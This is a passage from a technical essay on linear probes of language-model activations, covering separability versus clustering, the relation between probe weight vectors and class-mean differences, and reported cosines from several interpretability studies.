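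In the two most successful models, Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B, all 15 pairs were separable at the last layer. In Llama 3.2-3B, the only exception was computer science and electrical engineering. No pair was separable in the smallest model, GPT-2, although its average accuracy was still 96.68%. The separable pairs are unlikely to be due to chance. Each pair had over 31,000 abstracts, and by Cover's formula, even in the widest models, randomly labeled abstracts have only a 50% chance of being separable when there are 10,242 of them. The researchers had also excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because separation would have been trivial.

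This is good evidence that the fields are separable, but the word "clusters" rests on the same classifier results. Saglam and colleagues did make other measurements, none of which tests for clusters:

- A small number of directions, often under 10% of the total, accounted for nearly all the variance in the activations for a field. The activations for one field can lie close to a low-dimensional surface while those for another field lie on the same surface, right next to them.
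- Masking rare words left most pairs highly separable until the threshold reached 50–60%. This indicates which words the separation depends on, not how far apart the texts lie.
- For four types of safe and harmful prompts, they estimated Wasserstein distances, which measure how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. The two halves of a disc also have a positive Wasserstein distance, without any gap between them.

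In another experiment, they gave models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to think step by step. The two versions became separable at earlier layers than the scientific fields did, which they attribute partly to "tighter clustering". But the instruction might only shift every activation by roughly the same small amount. The activations would then resemble the slabs, with the question's content varying along the length and the instruction along the width. A classifier could separate the versions perfectly even if each prompt's nearest neighbour was the same question in the other version. Comparing distances within and between versions could distinguish these possibilities.

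Distances don't necessarily follow the same trend as separability. Saglam and colleagues found that separability increased toward the last layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) analyses a language model's activations for questionnaire statements grouped by psychological domain. It reports that the groups tended to become less distinct and more spread out in deeper layers. The two studies used different texts and labels, so their results don't conflict, but they illustrate why compactness should be measured separately.

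### Perfect probes and 77.5% purity

Tehenan and colleagues applied k-means clustering to the activations of objects in sentences that place objects relative to each other. They took the activations from layer 24 of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and projected them onto a two-dimensional plane before clustering. The clusters matched the spatial labels with a purity of 77.5%, so 22.5% of the activations fell into a cluster where a different label was the most common. Linear probes at the same layer had an accuracy of 1.00.

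The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the probes were applied to the last token before the full stop, while the clustering used the activations of particular objects. The plane came from a principal component analysis of the probes' weight vectors, so it already reflected the labels. This gave the clustering an advantage, which makes 77.5% less impressive.

Projecting onto such a plane can make classes look more clustered than they are. If we project the two slabs onto the y-axis, the direction of the probe that separates them, the purity of k-means rises from 50% to 100%. For the disc, k-means on the horizontal coordinate cuts at zero and also matches the labels perfectly, even though the projected points are densest at that boundary. Purity can therefore be high in a plane derived from probes when there is no gap between the classes, and we can infer little from it about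 distances in the original 3,072 dimensions.

One way to check the effect of a projection is to compare one fitted with the labels to one fitted without them. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) does this for speech sounds. It reduces the activations to 36 dimensions, once with principal component analysis, which ignores the labels, and once with a linear transform chosen to separate the sounds. It fits both on one set of speakers and measures clustering on another. A similar comparison for the spatial relations could show how much of the 77.5% depends on the choice of plane.

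### How to test for clusters

The most direct test is to cluster the full activations without labels and compare the clusters with the classes. The adjusted Rand index is a better measure for this than purity, which reaches 100% if every point is its own cluster. Because k-means tends to produce round clusters of similar size, a density-based method is also worth trying.

Another test is the silhouette score, which *LASA* (2026) uses to compare the layers of a language model. For each point, if a is the average distance to the other members of its group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is close to 1 when the point's group is tight and far from the others, and negative when another group is closer on average than its own. The scores average about 0.65 for the twelve sentences about cooking, sport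 and law in the two-dimensional picture, grouped by topic, and about 0.003 for the two slabs.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two classes can have a low silhouette score even if there is a gap between them. Suppose the earlier pair of normal distributions, with means 6 apart, has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. The best hyperplane still classifies almost every point correctly. But two points from the same class are typically 78.4 apart, and two from different classes 78.6, because most of both distances comes from small differences in thousands of directions that don't separate the classes. The silhouette score is again about 0.003, although the density halfway between the means is only about 2% of its value at either one. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) attributes its low scores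 partly to this effect, called distance concentration, and doesn't rely on them alone to choose a clustering.

The gap between the classes is easier to see in the probe's scores. For the two normal distributions, a histogram of scores has two humps with a deep valley between them. For the slabs it has an empty stretch, and for the disc it has a single hump that peaks at the boundary. The scores should come from held-out examples, because overfitting can create a gap in the training set. This test complements the comparison of distances, because classes can have a gap between their scores without being compact, as the slabs do.

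*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) covers seven language models and 36,308 examples with 28 emotion labels. It measures how well clusters match the labels separately from how well linear probes predict them, and interprets the probe results only as evidence that information about the labels is linearly recoverable. It also cautions that a probe for all the labels together doesn't directly test whether two similar emotions, such as fear and nervousness, are linearly separable from each other.

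## When does a probe's weight vector equal the difference between class means?

Tehenan and colleagues also state that the weight vector for a class is proportional to the mean of that class minus the mean of the others. This can be false even when the clusters are tight and the probe makes no errors. Whether it holds depends on how the activations spread around the means and how the researcher fits the probe. For a least-squares fit, a short calculation gives the exact relation between the weight vector and the difference in means.

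### The least-squares formula

A least-squares probe is an ordinary linear regression whose target y is 1 for examples of the class and 0 for all others. The fit picks the w and b that minimize the average of (w·x + b − y)². Let π be the share of examples that belong to the class, m their mean activation, r the mean activation of all other examples, and δ = m − r the mean difference. Let Σ be the total covariance, which describes how all the activations vary around their overall mean.

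For any w, the best b makes the average error zero. Substituting that b and setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

Σw = Cov(x, y),

where Cov(x, y) lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. Since y is 1 inside the class and 0 outside it, the average of xy is πm. The average of y is π, and the average of x is πm + (1 − π)r. So

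Cov(x, y) = πm − π(πm + (1 − π)r) = π(1 − π)δ,

and, if Σ has an inverse,

w = π(1 − π) Σ⁻¹δ.

This result assumes nothing about the shape of the classes. The factor π(1 − π) affects only the length of w, so w points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ. The weight vector is therefore proportional to the mean difference δ exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ changes the direction of every vector except the eigenvectors. This happens if both classes spread equally in all directions around their means, or if they are elongated but δ lies exactly along one of the axes of the elongation.

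The formula depends on the probe having a bias b. Without one, the same calculation gives w = πM⁻¹m, where M is the average of xxᵀ, the matrix of second moments about the origin rather than the mean. The weight vector is then computed from the class mean m instead of the mean difference. Suppose two equally common classes have means (10, 1) and (10, −1), and each has variance 1 along both axes and no covariance. The mean difference is vertical, and so is the weight vector of a probe with a bias. Without a bias, w is about (0.05, 0.25), which is 11 degrees off vertical. The first coordinate is about 10 in both classes, so the fit uses it in place of the missing bias.

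Subtracting the overall mean from every activation beforehand removes the problem. Marks and Tegmark (2023) center their data this way and then use probes without a bias in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language models represent whether a statement is true.

### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

The total covariance combines the spread within the two groups and the distance between them:

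Σ = S + π(1 − π)δδᵀ.

Here S is the pooled covariance, the average of the class's own covariance and that of the other examples, weighted by their shares. Substituting this into Σw = π(1 − π)δ gives

Sw = π(1 − π)(1 − δ·w)δ.

The term δ·w is the gap between the two groups' average scores. In a least-squares fit, this gap is less than 1 if S has an inverse, so the factor in front of δ is positive. The weight vector is therefore a positive multiple of S⁻¹δ, the direction given by linear discriminant analysis. That method, which dates to a 1936 paper by R. A. Fisher, finds the direction along which the group means are farthest apart relative to the spread within the groups.

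Logistic regression leads to the same direction under stronger assumptions. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance S, the log odds that x belongs to the class are a linear function of x with weight vector S⁻¹δ. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds this function. Marks and Tegmark prove the result by first whitening the activations, which means multiplying them by S^(−1/2) to make both clouds round. By symmetry, the weight vector for two round clouds of the same size must point along the difference between their means, and converting this vector back to the original coordinates gives S⁻¹δ.

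A one-vs-rest probe separates one class from a mixture of all the others, and that mixture is rarely round. In the picture with twelve sentences, each topic's cloud is round, but the pooled sport and law sentences stretch along the line between their two means. A least-squares probe for cooking gives less weight to this direction. Its weight vector is proportional to (0.53, 1), which is 9 degrees from the mean difference (3, 4).

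A softmax probe depends on the spread within each class separately. If all classes are normally distributed with the same covariance S, the ideal weight vector for a class with mean m is S⁻¹m, plus any vector shared by all classes, since adding the same vector to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the classes are also equally common and the fit penalizes large weights, the fitted weight vectors sum to zero. For round classes, each weight vector is then proportional to the class mean minus the overall mean. For cooking, this difference is (4, 5) − (2, 7/3) = (2, 8/3), which has the same direction as (3, 4). So for round classes, the claim can hold for a softmax probe even when it fails for a one-vs-rest probe on the same data.

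### A weight vector 78.6 degrees from the mean difference

The angle can be much larger when some directions are noisier than others. Suppose two equally common groups are normally distributed, each with a variance of 100 along the first axis, a variance of 1 along the second and no covariance. Their mean difference is (10, 1). Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides each coordinate by its variance, so w is proportional to (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1). The dot product of (0.1, 1) and (10, 1) is 2, and their lengths are about 1.005 and 10.05. The cosine is therefore 0.198, and the angle between w and the mean difference is 78.6 degrees.

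Along the horizontal axis, the class means differ by 10 and the standard deviation is 10. Along the vertical axis, both numbers are 1. The two axes are equally useful for telling the classes apart, but a difference of one unit is much weaker evidence on the horizontal axis, so the probe gives the horizontal coordinate a tenth of the weight it gives the vertical one. The weight vector is therefore almost vertical, while the difference between the means is almost horizontal.

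Using the mean difference as the weight vector instead gives the first coordinate ten times the weight of the second. The first coordinate then contributes 10,000 of the score's total variance of 10,001, so the second hardly affects the score. With the threshold halfway between the means, the accuracy is 69%, about the same as for either coordinate alone, compared with 76% along w.

The weight vector shows how to combine the coordinates to tell the classes apart, and the mean difference shows how far apart the classes are along each coordinate. A small weight can mean that a coordinate doesn't differ between the classes, or that it differs a lot but is very noisy.

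This "noise" can be information about something else. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. If both true and false statements vary in that feature, logistic regression tilts the weight vector to reduce the feature's influence on the score. This improves classification, but the weight vector no longer points along the truth direction.

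"The Geometry of Truth" proposes mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between class means directly as the weight vector. This vector, θ, is the mean activation of true statements minus the mean activation of false ones. The probe estimates the probability that a statement with activation x is true as σ(θᵀx), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. For new statements from the same dataset, the paper uses σ(θᵀS⁻¹x) instead, where S is the covariance of activations within the classes. This is linear discriminant analysis. The paper uses the plain version on other datasets because their covariance can't be determined from the training data. Averaged over such datasets, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, but less accurate on the 7-billion-parameter model.

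The mean difference matches the truth direction only if true and false statements are the same on average in every other respect. If the true statements in a dataset were also longer, the mean difference would include a component for length. Marks and Tegmark tried to avoid this problem in their dataset. For false statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", they drew each wrong country with the frequency it had among the true statements, so that a statement ending in "China" was not especially likely to be true.

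Gao, Zhu and colleagues (*RAPTOR*, 2026) compared the accuracy of the two kinds of direction more widely, on six language models and six datasets. Their logistic probes, with a penalty tuned on separate validation data, were on average 7.15 percentage points more accurate across layers than a mean-difference probe with its threshold halfway between the means. When they picked the best layer for each method, the advantage was 3.96 points, and it varied by dataset. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the logistic probe scored 99.9% and the mean-difference probe 99.3% on statements about the locations of cities. On CounterFact, a more varied collection of factual statements, they scored 90.9% and 83.4%. One would expect this pattern if the mean difference includes noisy directions that logistic regression discounts, although some of the gap may come from the choice of threshold.

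### How large the angle can get

The angle between w and δ can be large even when both classify almost every example correctly. If the mean difference in the example were (100, 10) instead of (10, 1), the groups would be ten standard deviations apart along each axis. Both w and δ would then classify more than 99.9999% of examples correctly, but the angle between them would still be 78.6 degrees, because multiplying δ by ten also multiplies S⁻¹δ by ten and leaves both directions unchanged.

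The angle does have a limit, which depends on how unequal the spread is. Let A be the largest eigenvalue of S, which is the variance within the groups along their widest direction, and let a be the smallest. Every eigenvalue λ lies between them, so (λ − a)(A − λ) ≥ 0, or equivalently λ² + aA ≤ (a + A)λ. Applying this along each eigenvector of S and adding up the results gives

|Sw|² + aA|w|² ≤ (a + A) w·Sw.

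The left side is at least 2√(aA)|w||Sw|, because a sum of two squares is never less than twice the product of their roots. Since Sw is a positive multiple of δ, dividing by (a + A)|w||Sw| gives a lower bound for the cosine of the angle between w and δ:

cosine ≥ 2√κ/(1 + κ),

where κ = A/a is the condition number. This is a form of the Kantorovich inequality. The bound is always above zero, so the angle is always less than 90 degrees.

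For κ = 1, the bound is 1 and the two directions coincide. For κ = 100, the bound is 0.198. The example has exactly this value, so no other mean difference could give a larger angle with that covariance. This worst case occurs when the group means are the same number of standard deviations apart along the widest and narrowest directions and don't differ along any other direction. For κ = 10,000, the bound is 0.02, which allows an angle of almost 89 degrees.

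A typical angle can be much smaller than the worst case. Suppose a space has thousands of dimensions, half with a variance of 100 and half with a variance of 1, and the mean difference points in a random direction. The angle is then about 44 degrees (a cosine of about 0.71). The condition number alone doesn't determine the angle in a real layer, which also depends on how much of the mean difference lies along the wide and narrow directions.

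A small dataset can also make the weight vector point in a different direction from δ, the difference between the class means. With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, and many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. A common choice is the shortest one. It gives every training example of the class a score of 1 and every other training example a score of 0, so it must be perpendicular to all the differences between training examples in the same group. It therefore points along the part of δ that is perpendicular to those differences.

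Tsatsos's set of prompts has 450 examples, and the narrowest model he examined has 3,584 dimensions. If the activations in each class were normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, an unlimited sample would give w the direction of δ. With only 450 examples, the differences within the two classes span 448 dimensions, which contain on average 448/3,584, or 12.5%, of the squared length of the measured mean difference. With this part removed, the weight vector has a cosine of √0.875 = 0.935 with the mean difference in the same sample, an angle of about 21 degrees.

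### How fitting selects one of many hyperplanes

If a hyperplane separates the training examples with a margin, many slightly different hyperplanes separate them too. They all have zero training error, so the regularization penalty, the loss function and the length of training determine which one the probe uses.

A ridge penalty adds a multiple of |w|² to the loss and so discourages long weight vectors. In least squares, this has the same effect on the direction of w as adding a constant λ to the variance in every direction: w becomes proportional to (S + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix. When λ is much larger than all the variances, S hardly matters and w has almost the same direction as δ. For the two groups with variances of 100 and 1, the results are:

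| Constant λ added to each variance | Angle between w and δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6° | 76.0% |
| 1 | 73.1° | 74.9% |
| 10 | 39.3° | 70.8% |
| 100 | 5.5° | 69.5% |
| Very large | 0° | 69.3% |

Logistic regression has the same limit. A very strong penalty keeps w so close to zero that the loss is nearly linear in w, and with the bias at its best value, the loss falls fastest along δ. The first step of gradient descent on centered data also goes in this direction if w and b start at zero. Every example then gets a probability of one half, so the step is proportional to the average of (y − ½)x. Because x averages to zero, this equals the average of yx, which is π(1 − π)δ. A researcher who stops training very early therefore gets a weight vector that points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference.

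These limits apply to the coordinates in which the researcher fits the probe. Gao and colleagues, like Tsatsos, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting, then convert the weights back. In the example, this rescaling makes the two coordinates of the mean difference equal, and the fitted weights are then equal at every penalty strength. Converting them back gives the direction (0.1, 1), which is 78.6 degrees from the mean difference in the original coordinates, even with an extremely strong penalty.

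The opposite extreme is to train for a long time without a penalty. On separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum at any finite w, because lengthening a weight vector that classifies every example correctly always reduces the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that w keeps growing while its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. This direction is perpendicular to the separating hyperplane with the greatest possible distance to the nearest training examples.

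This happens because an example that the probe classifies correctly with a large margin contributes to each step roughly in proportion to e^(−s), where s is the size of its score. As w grows, all scores grow in proportion, so the examples nearest the boundary outweigh the rest by an ever larger factor. Eventually w is almost entirely a weighted sum of these nearest examples, called support vectors, and the averages of the two groups no longer matter.

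For the twelve sentences, the maximum-margin direction for cooking is (1, 2), which is 10.3 degrees from the mean difference. It depends only on the cooking sentence at (4, 4), the sport sentence at (3, 1) and the law sentence at (−1, 3). The gap between cooking and the other topics is 3.13 units wide along this direction, 3.12 along the least-squares direction and 3.00 along the mean difference, and all three directions give perfect accuracy.

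Adding one cooking sentence at (5, 2) would rotate the maximum-margin direction by 18 degrees, to (1, 1). This would happen even with a thousand sentences at each of the original twelve points, although the mean difference would then hardly change. So the direction of a probe near this limit can depend on a few unusual or mislabeled examples.

During training, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. The loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/t. Halving the remaining difference in direction requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. If training stops when the loss looks small, w may therefore still be far from the maximum-margin direction.

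The limit also depends on the optimizer and on how the bias is handled. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each coordinate, can lead to a different direction. Handling the bias by appending a constant 1 to every activation vector changes the limit because the bias then counts toward the length by which the margin is divided. Soudry and colleagues also describe an earlier result that a ridge penalty leads to the maximum-margin direction as its strength approaches zero. On separable data, changing only the strength of the penalty can therefore move a logistic probe from the mean difference to a direction that depends on a few examples.

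Gao and colleagues measured how much probe directions depend on the particular training examples. They removed a random 20% of the examples, refitted the probe, repeated this 20 times and calculated the average absolute cosine between the resulting directions. The median across models and datasets was 0.90 for probes with their tuned penalty and 0.81 for probes with a fixed one. Mean differences were more stable on average than either, as expected, since they weight all examples in a group equally.

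### Recovering the mean difference from a fitted probe

Neuroscientists faced the same distinction when they began to train linear classifiers on brain recordings. They often took a large weight as a sign that the corresponding electrode or brain region responded to the experimental condition. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple counterexample. One channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly by subtracting the second channel from the first. The second channel's weight has the same magnitude as the first's, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

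Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector a filter, because it extracts a signal and suppresses everything else. An activation pattern, by contrast, describes how the signal appears in the recorded data. For a single probe, the activation pattern is proportional to Σw, the total covariance times the weight vector. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. In the heartbeat example, the score equals the signal and the second channel is independent of it, so the activation pattern is (1, 0).

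For a least-squares probe, the activation pattern Σw points exactly along the mean difference δ, because w solves Σw = π(1 − π)δ. In the example with within-group variances of 100 and 1, the total variances are 125 and 1.25, and the total covariance is 2.5. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weight vector (0.1, 1) gives (15, 1.5), which is 1.5 times the mean difference (10, 1).

In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, with means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The second channel has no class information, but it gets twice as much weight because it helps cancel the noise in the first. With the variances and covariance in this example, using both channels raises the accuracy from about 93% for the first channel alone to 99%. The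 activation pattern is again (1, 0).

Their measurements from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, allow a test against known physics, because a single source in the brain should produce a smooth distribution of voltages across the electrodes. Haufe and colleagues extracted five components of brain rhythms and checked how well a single simulated source could reproduce each one. The correlation with the best simulated source was between 0.96 and 0.98 for the activation patterns, but only between 0.27 and 0.56 for the filters. These filters came from a method that doesn't use class labels, but the relation between filter and pattern is the same as for a probe.

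Haufe and colleagues note that the match with the mean difference may not be exact when the fit includes a penalty or a loss other than squared error. In the picture with twelve sentences, the maximum-margin direction is 10.3 degrees from the mean difference and its activation pattern is 0.9 degrees away, so the conversion removes most of the error. But if the weight vector is already the mean difference, as in mass-mean probing, multiplying it by Σ generally turns it away from the mean difference, in this case by 5.4 degrees. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (Yadav, Romero and colleagues, 2026) applies the conversion to logistic classifiers with a ridge penalty, for which it is an approximation.

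A researcher who only wants the mean difference can calculate it from the labeled activations without training a probe. Haufe and colleagues note that a least-squares classifier improves the prediction of the label, but its activation pattern contains only what one could get by looking at each channel separately. Converting a probe's weights to the mean difference is more useful when someone has published the weights and the covariance of the activations but not the activations themselves.

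### When a network's own weights match its class means

In some trained networks, the weight vectors of the final classifier line up with the mean differences. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image network on seven datasets with the same number of images in each class. They continued training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The last step in each network is a linear classifier, so they could compare its weight vectors directly with the means of the activations it receives.

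As training continued, the activations of training images in the same class moved closer to their class mean, relative to the distances between classes. The centered means, which are the class means minus the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. With three classes, they approached the corners of an equilateral triangle. The weight vector for each class became nearly proportional to its centered mean. If a fraction π of the images belong to a class with mean m, and the remaining images have mean r, the overall mean is πm + (1 − π)r. The centered mean is then (1 − π)δ, which has the same direction as the mean difference δ = m − r. Papyan and colleagues named these changes neural collapse.

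The least-squares formula explains why the weights and means align. Once the spread within classes has disappeared, the total covariance Σ reflects only the differences between class means. These means are equally long and equally far apart, so the covariance is the same in every direction they span. Each mean difference δ is then an eigenvector of Σ, which is the condition for w to be proportional to δ. Papyan and colleagues prove this alignment for both least squares and the maximum-margin classifier, so the two methods give the same directions here, although they give different ones for the twelve sentences. The proofs treat the activations as fixed, so they also apply to a softmax probe trained afterwards on fully collapsed activations for the same classes.

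The same alignment can't be assumed for a probe on a middle layer of a language model, because Papyan and colleagues measured the last layer, on the training images and for the classes that the network had learned to predict. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms their finding on training data but reports that the collapse does not carry over to test images for a ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on a standard set of small photographs. Doimo found that even in an image classifier, the classes form separate density peaks only in the last few layers.

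The arrangement of classes under neural collapse also doesn't fit Tehenan and colleagues' interpretation of opposite weight vectors as a sign of opposite relations. With C classes, the cosine between any two centered means approaches −1/(C − 1). For six spatial relations, every pair would have a cosine of −0.2, so "above" would be no more opposite to "below" than to "left of".

Keeping activations of the same class apart also helps a language model predict what comes next. Two sentences that both contain "above" can name different objects, and the prediction depends on that information. Activations therefore still vary within the class, and they may vary more in some directions than in others. One has to measure how far a probe's weight vector lies from the difference between class means in such a layer.

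## How far apart are the two directions in language models?

The angle between a probe's weight vector and the mean difference can exceed 70 degrees. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared these two directions for 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three late layers in each of two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

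They had each model answer questions step by step and recorded the activation at every token of its reasoning. They then told the model to answer the same question immediately, and replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a recorded one. If the model then answered correctly, they labeled the recorded activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". The probes predict this label from the activation alone. On questions left out of training, a probe scored a recovering activation above a failed one with an average probability of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen at the middle of the three layers.

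The probes used logistic regression on standardized activations, with equal numbers of examples from each class and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. Mehrafarin and Konstas converted the weights back to the original coordinates and computed the activation pattern and the mean difference from the same training activations. The pattern and the mean difference had a median cosine of 0.99 in both models. The weight vector and the pattern had a median cosine of only 0.30 in LLaMA (73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen (77 degrees). Since the pattern nearly coincides with the mean difference, the weight vector must be far from the mean difference too. For a probe with exactly the median LLaMA values, their cosine would lie between 0.16 and 0.43.

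The 0.99 provides little information about how the models represent anything, because a least-squares probe's activation pattern points along the mean difference whatever the labels are. It mainly confirms that the logistic probes behaved much like least-squares ones. The 0.30 and 0.23 are more informative because they depend on how the activations spread and how the probes were fitted.

### What a cosine of 0.3 means in 4,096 dimensions

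An activation in LLaMA 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. LLaMA's cosine of 0.30 is 19 standard deviations above zero, so the two directions are clearly related. But most of the weight vector is perpendicular to the other direction. The share of its squared length that lies along that direction is the square of the cosine, which is 9% for LLaMA and 5% for Qwen.

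Random directions are also too easy a baseline, because the weight vector w of a least-squares probe is always less than 90 degrees from the mean difference δ in its training data, even if the labels are random.

Suppose half the directions in a high-dimensional space have a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. Even with random labels, the cosine between w and δ would be about 0.2 if there were many more examples than dimensions. A researcher can find the baseline for a real layer by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe and measuring the cosine again.

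### How much each direction changes with the training data

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine similarity between these versions was 0.82 for LLaMA's weight vectors and 0.84 for Qwen's, but 0.99 for the mean differences. They conclude that the mean difference is a stable property of a task and layer, while the weight vector varies with the training questions.

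The contrast may be larger than these figures suggest, because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their questions. A rough model treats each estimate as a fixed direction plus independent noise from each question, where v is the noise's share of the squared length. The expected cosine is then 1 − v/4 for the overlapping training sets and 1 − v for sets that share no questions. A cosine of 0.82 implies v = 0.72, so two separate sets of questions would give a cosine of 0.28. For the mean difference, the cosine would fall from 0.99 to 0.96. The estimate of 0.28 is probably too low, since it comes from the least similar pair, and a fitted weight vector isn't a simple average over questions.

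Noise of this kind also lowers the cosine between the weight vector and the mean difference. Gao and colleagues analyze ridge logistic regression in an idealized model where activations are normally distributed with equal spread in all directions. If two probes trained on independent samples each have a cosine of c with the noise-free direction, the cosine between them is about c². By this rule, a cosine of 0.28 between probes implies that each has a cosine of 0.53 with the noise-free direction. If the noise is perpendicular to the mean difference, correcting for it would raise the cosine between the weight vector and the mean difference from 0.30 to about 0.57. Sampling noise could therefore explain part of the angle in LLaMA, but the correction would only reduce that angle from 73 to about 55 degrees.

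Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, compared directions from training sets with no topics in common. They used pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The models were AfroLlama, a model for African languages, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers repeatedly divided fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight (28 and 32 pairs), and calculated a mean difference and a logistic probe's weight vector from each group.

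The mean differences agreed more closely than the weight vectors in all 23 combinations of model, language and method of reading the activations (from the final token or averaged over all tokens). In 17 of them, the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. The median cosine across the combinations was 0.52 for mean differences and 0.18 for weight vectors. The table gives the final-token results for two of the Gemma models. The accuracy is for a separate probe at the same layer, trained on other topics.

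| Model and language | Cosine between mean differences | Cosine between weight vectors | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, English | 0.88 | 0.68 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Hausa | 0.76 | 0.29 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Yoruba | 0.43 | 0.18 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, English | 0.81 | 0.40 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Hausa | 0.61 | 0.15 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, Yoruba | 0.22 | 0.12 | 62.5 |

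High accuracy doesn't guarantee a reproducible weight vector. In the 12B model, a probe classified almost every English message correctly, but the weight vectors from two groups of topics were 67 degrees apart. The mean difference isn't always reproducible either, as the results for Yoruba show.

Said and colleagues chose each layer to maximize the agreement between mean differences on ten other topics, which favors the mean difference in this comparison. They note that they did not repeat the comparison at layers chosen for stable probe weights and that they used the same penalty setting throughout, both of which could affect the result.

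Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty made probe directions more stable in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Stability also varied by layer. At the most stable layer for each combination, the median cosine between refitted directions rounded to 1.00 for both tuned probes and mean differences. The refits shared most of their examples, however, which made the test easier to pass.

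Mean differences usually become more stable with more examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calculated them at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 datasets on the behavior and personality of AI assistants. For most datasets, the mean difference from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with the one from all 500 pairs. The 150 pairs were among the 500, so this overstates how closely independent samples would agree. Under the same simple noise model, a cosine of 0.95 here corresponds to about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150 pairs.

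### Stable directions that depend on the examples

A direction can be reproducible and still depend on how the researcher wrote the examples. Braun compared seven types of prompt for eliciting the same behaviors. The types differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Mean-difference directions from different prompt types had cosines with each other between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet for prompts with an instruction and no answer, a direction computed from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data direction on most datasets. Resampling one set of prompts can't reveal how much the direction depends on the prompt format, because every sample has the same format.

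Said and colleagues give an example of a stable direction that tracked sentence length instead of sentiment. In AfroLlama's activations for Yoruba, averaged over tokens, the sentiment direction at layer 2 had a split-half agreement of 0.94, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction that separated long sentences from short ones. Their main results include only layers where this cosine was below 0.15.

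Different datasets can also give different directions for nominally the same concept. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Directions from the two datasets typically had a cosine of only 0.2 to 0.4 with each other, whether they came from trained probes or mean differences. A direction from one dataset still ranked a rhetorical question above an informational one in the other dataset about 70 to 80% of the time.

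### Cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 for rhetorical questions

Yao and colleagues also compared the mean difference with trained weight vectors within each dataset. The cosine was mostly below 0.7 on the Twitter questions and about 0.5 on the Reddit questions. The cosine between the weight vectors of two kinds of trained probe, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, was close to 1. Agreement between trained probes is therefore not evidence that either matches the mean difference.

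On the Reddit data, the trained probes separated the classes only slightly better than the mean difference, but the two directions ranked individual questions quite differently. Yao and colleagues compared the top fifth of each ranking, the questions ranked as most rhetorical, and found that the two groups had only about 40% of their members in common.

These cosines are higher than those of Mehrafarin and Konstas, but the two sets aren't directly comparable because Yao and colleagues first reduced the activations to the 64 directions of greatest variance. In 64 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125, so a cosine of 0.5 is only four standard deviations above zero.

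The reduction probably also brings the two directions closer together. A least-squares probe enlarges its weights most along the directions with the smallest variance, which the reduction discards. The mean difference loses much less. When Yao and colleagues used all dimensions instead, its ability to separate the classes changed by less than one percentage point.

### What the 0.97 cosine in the spatial study measures

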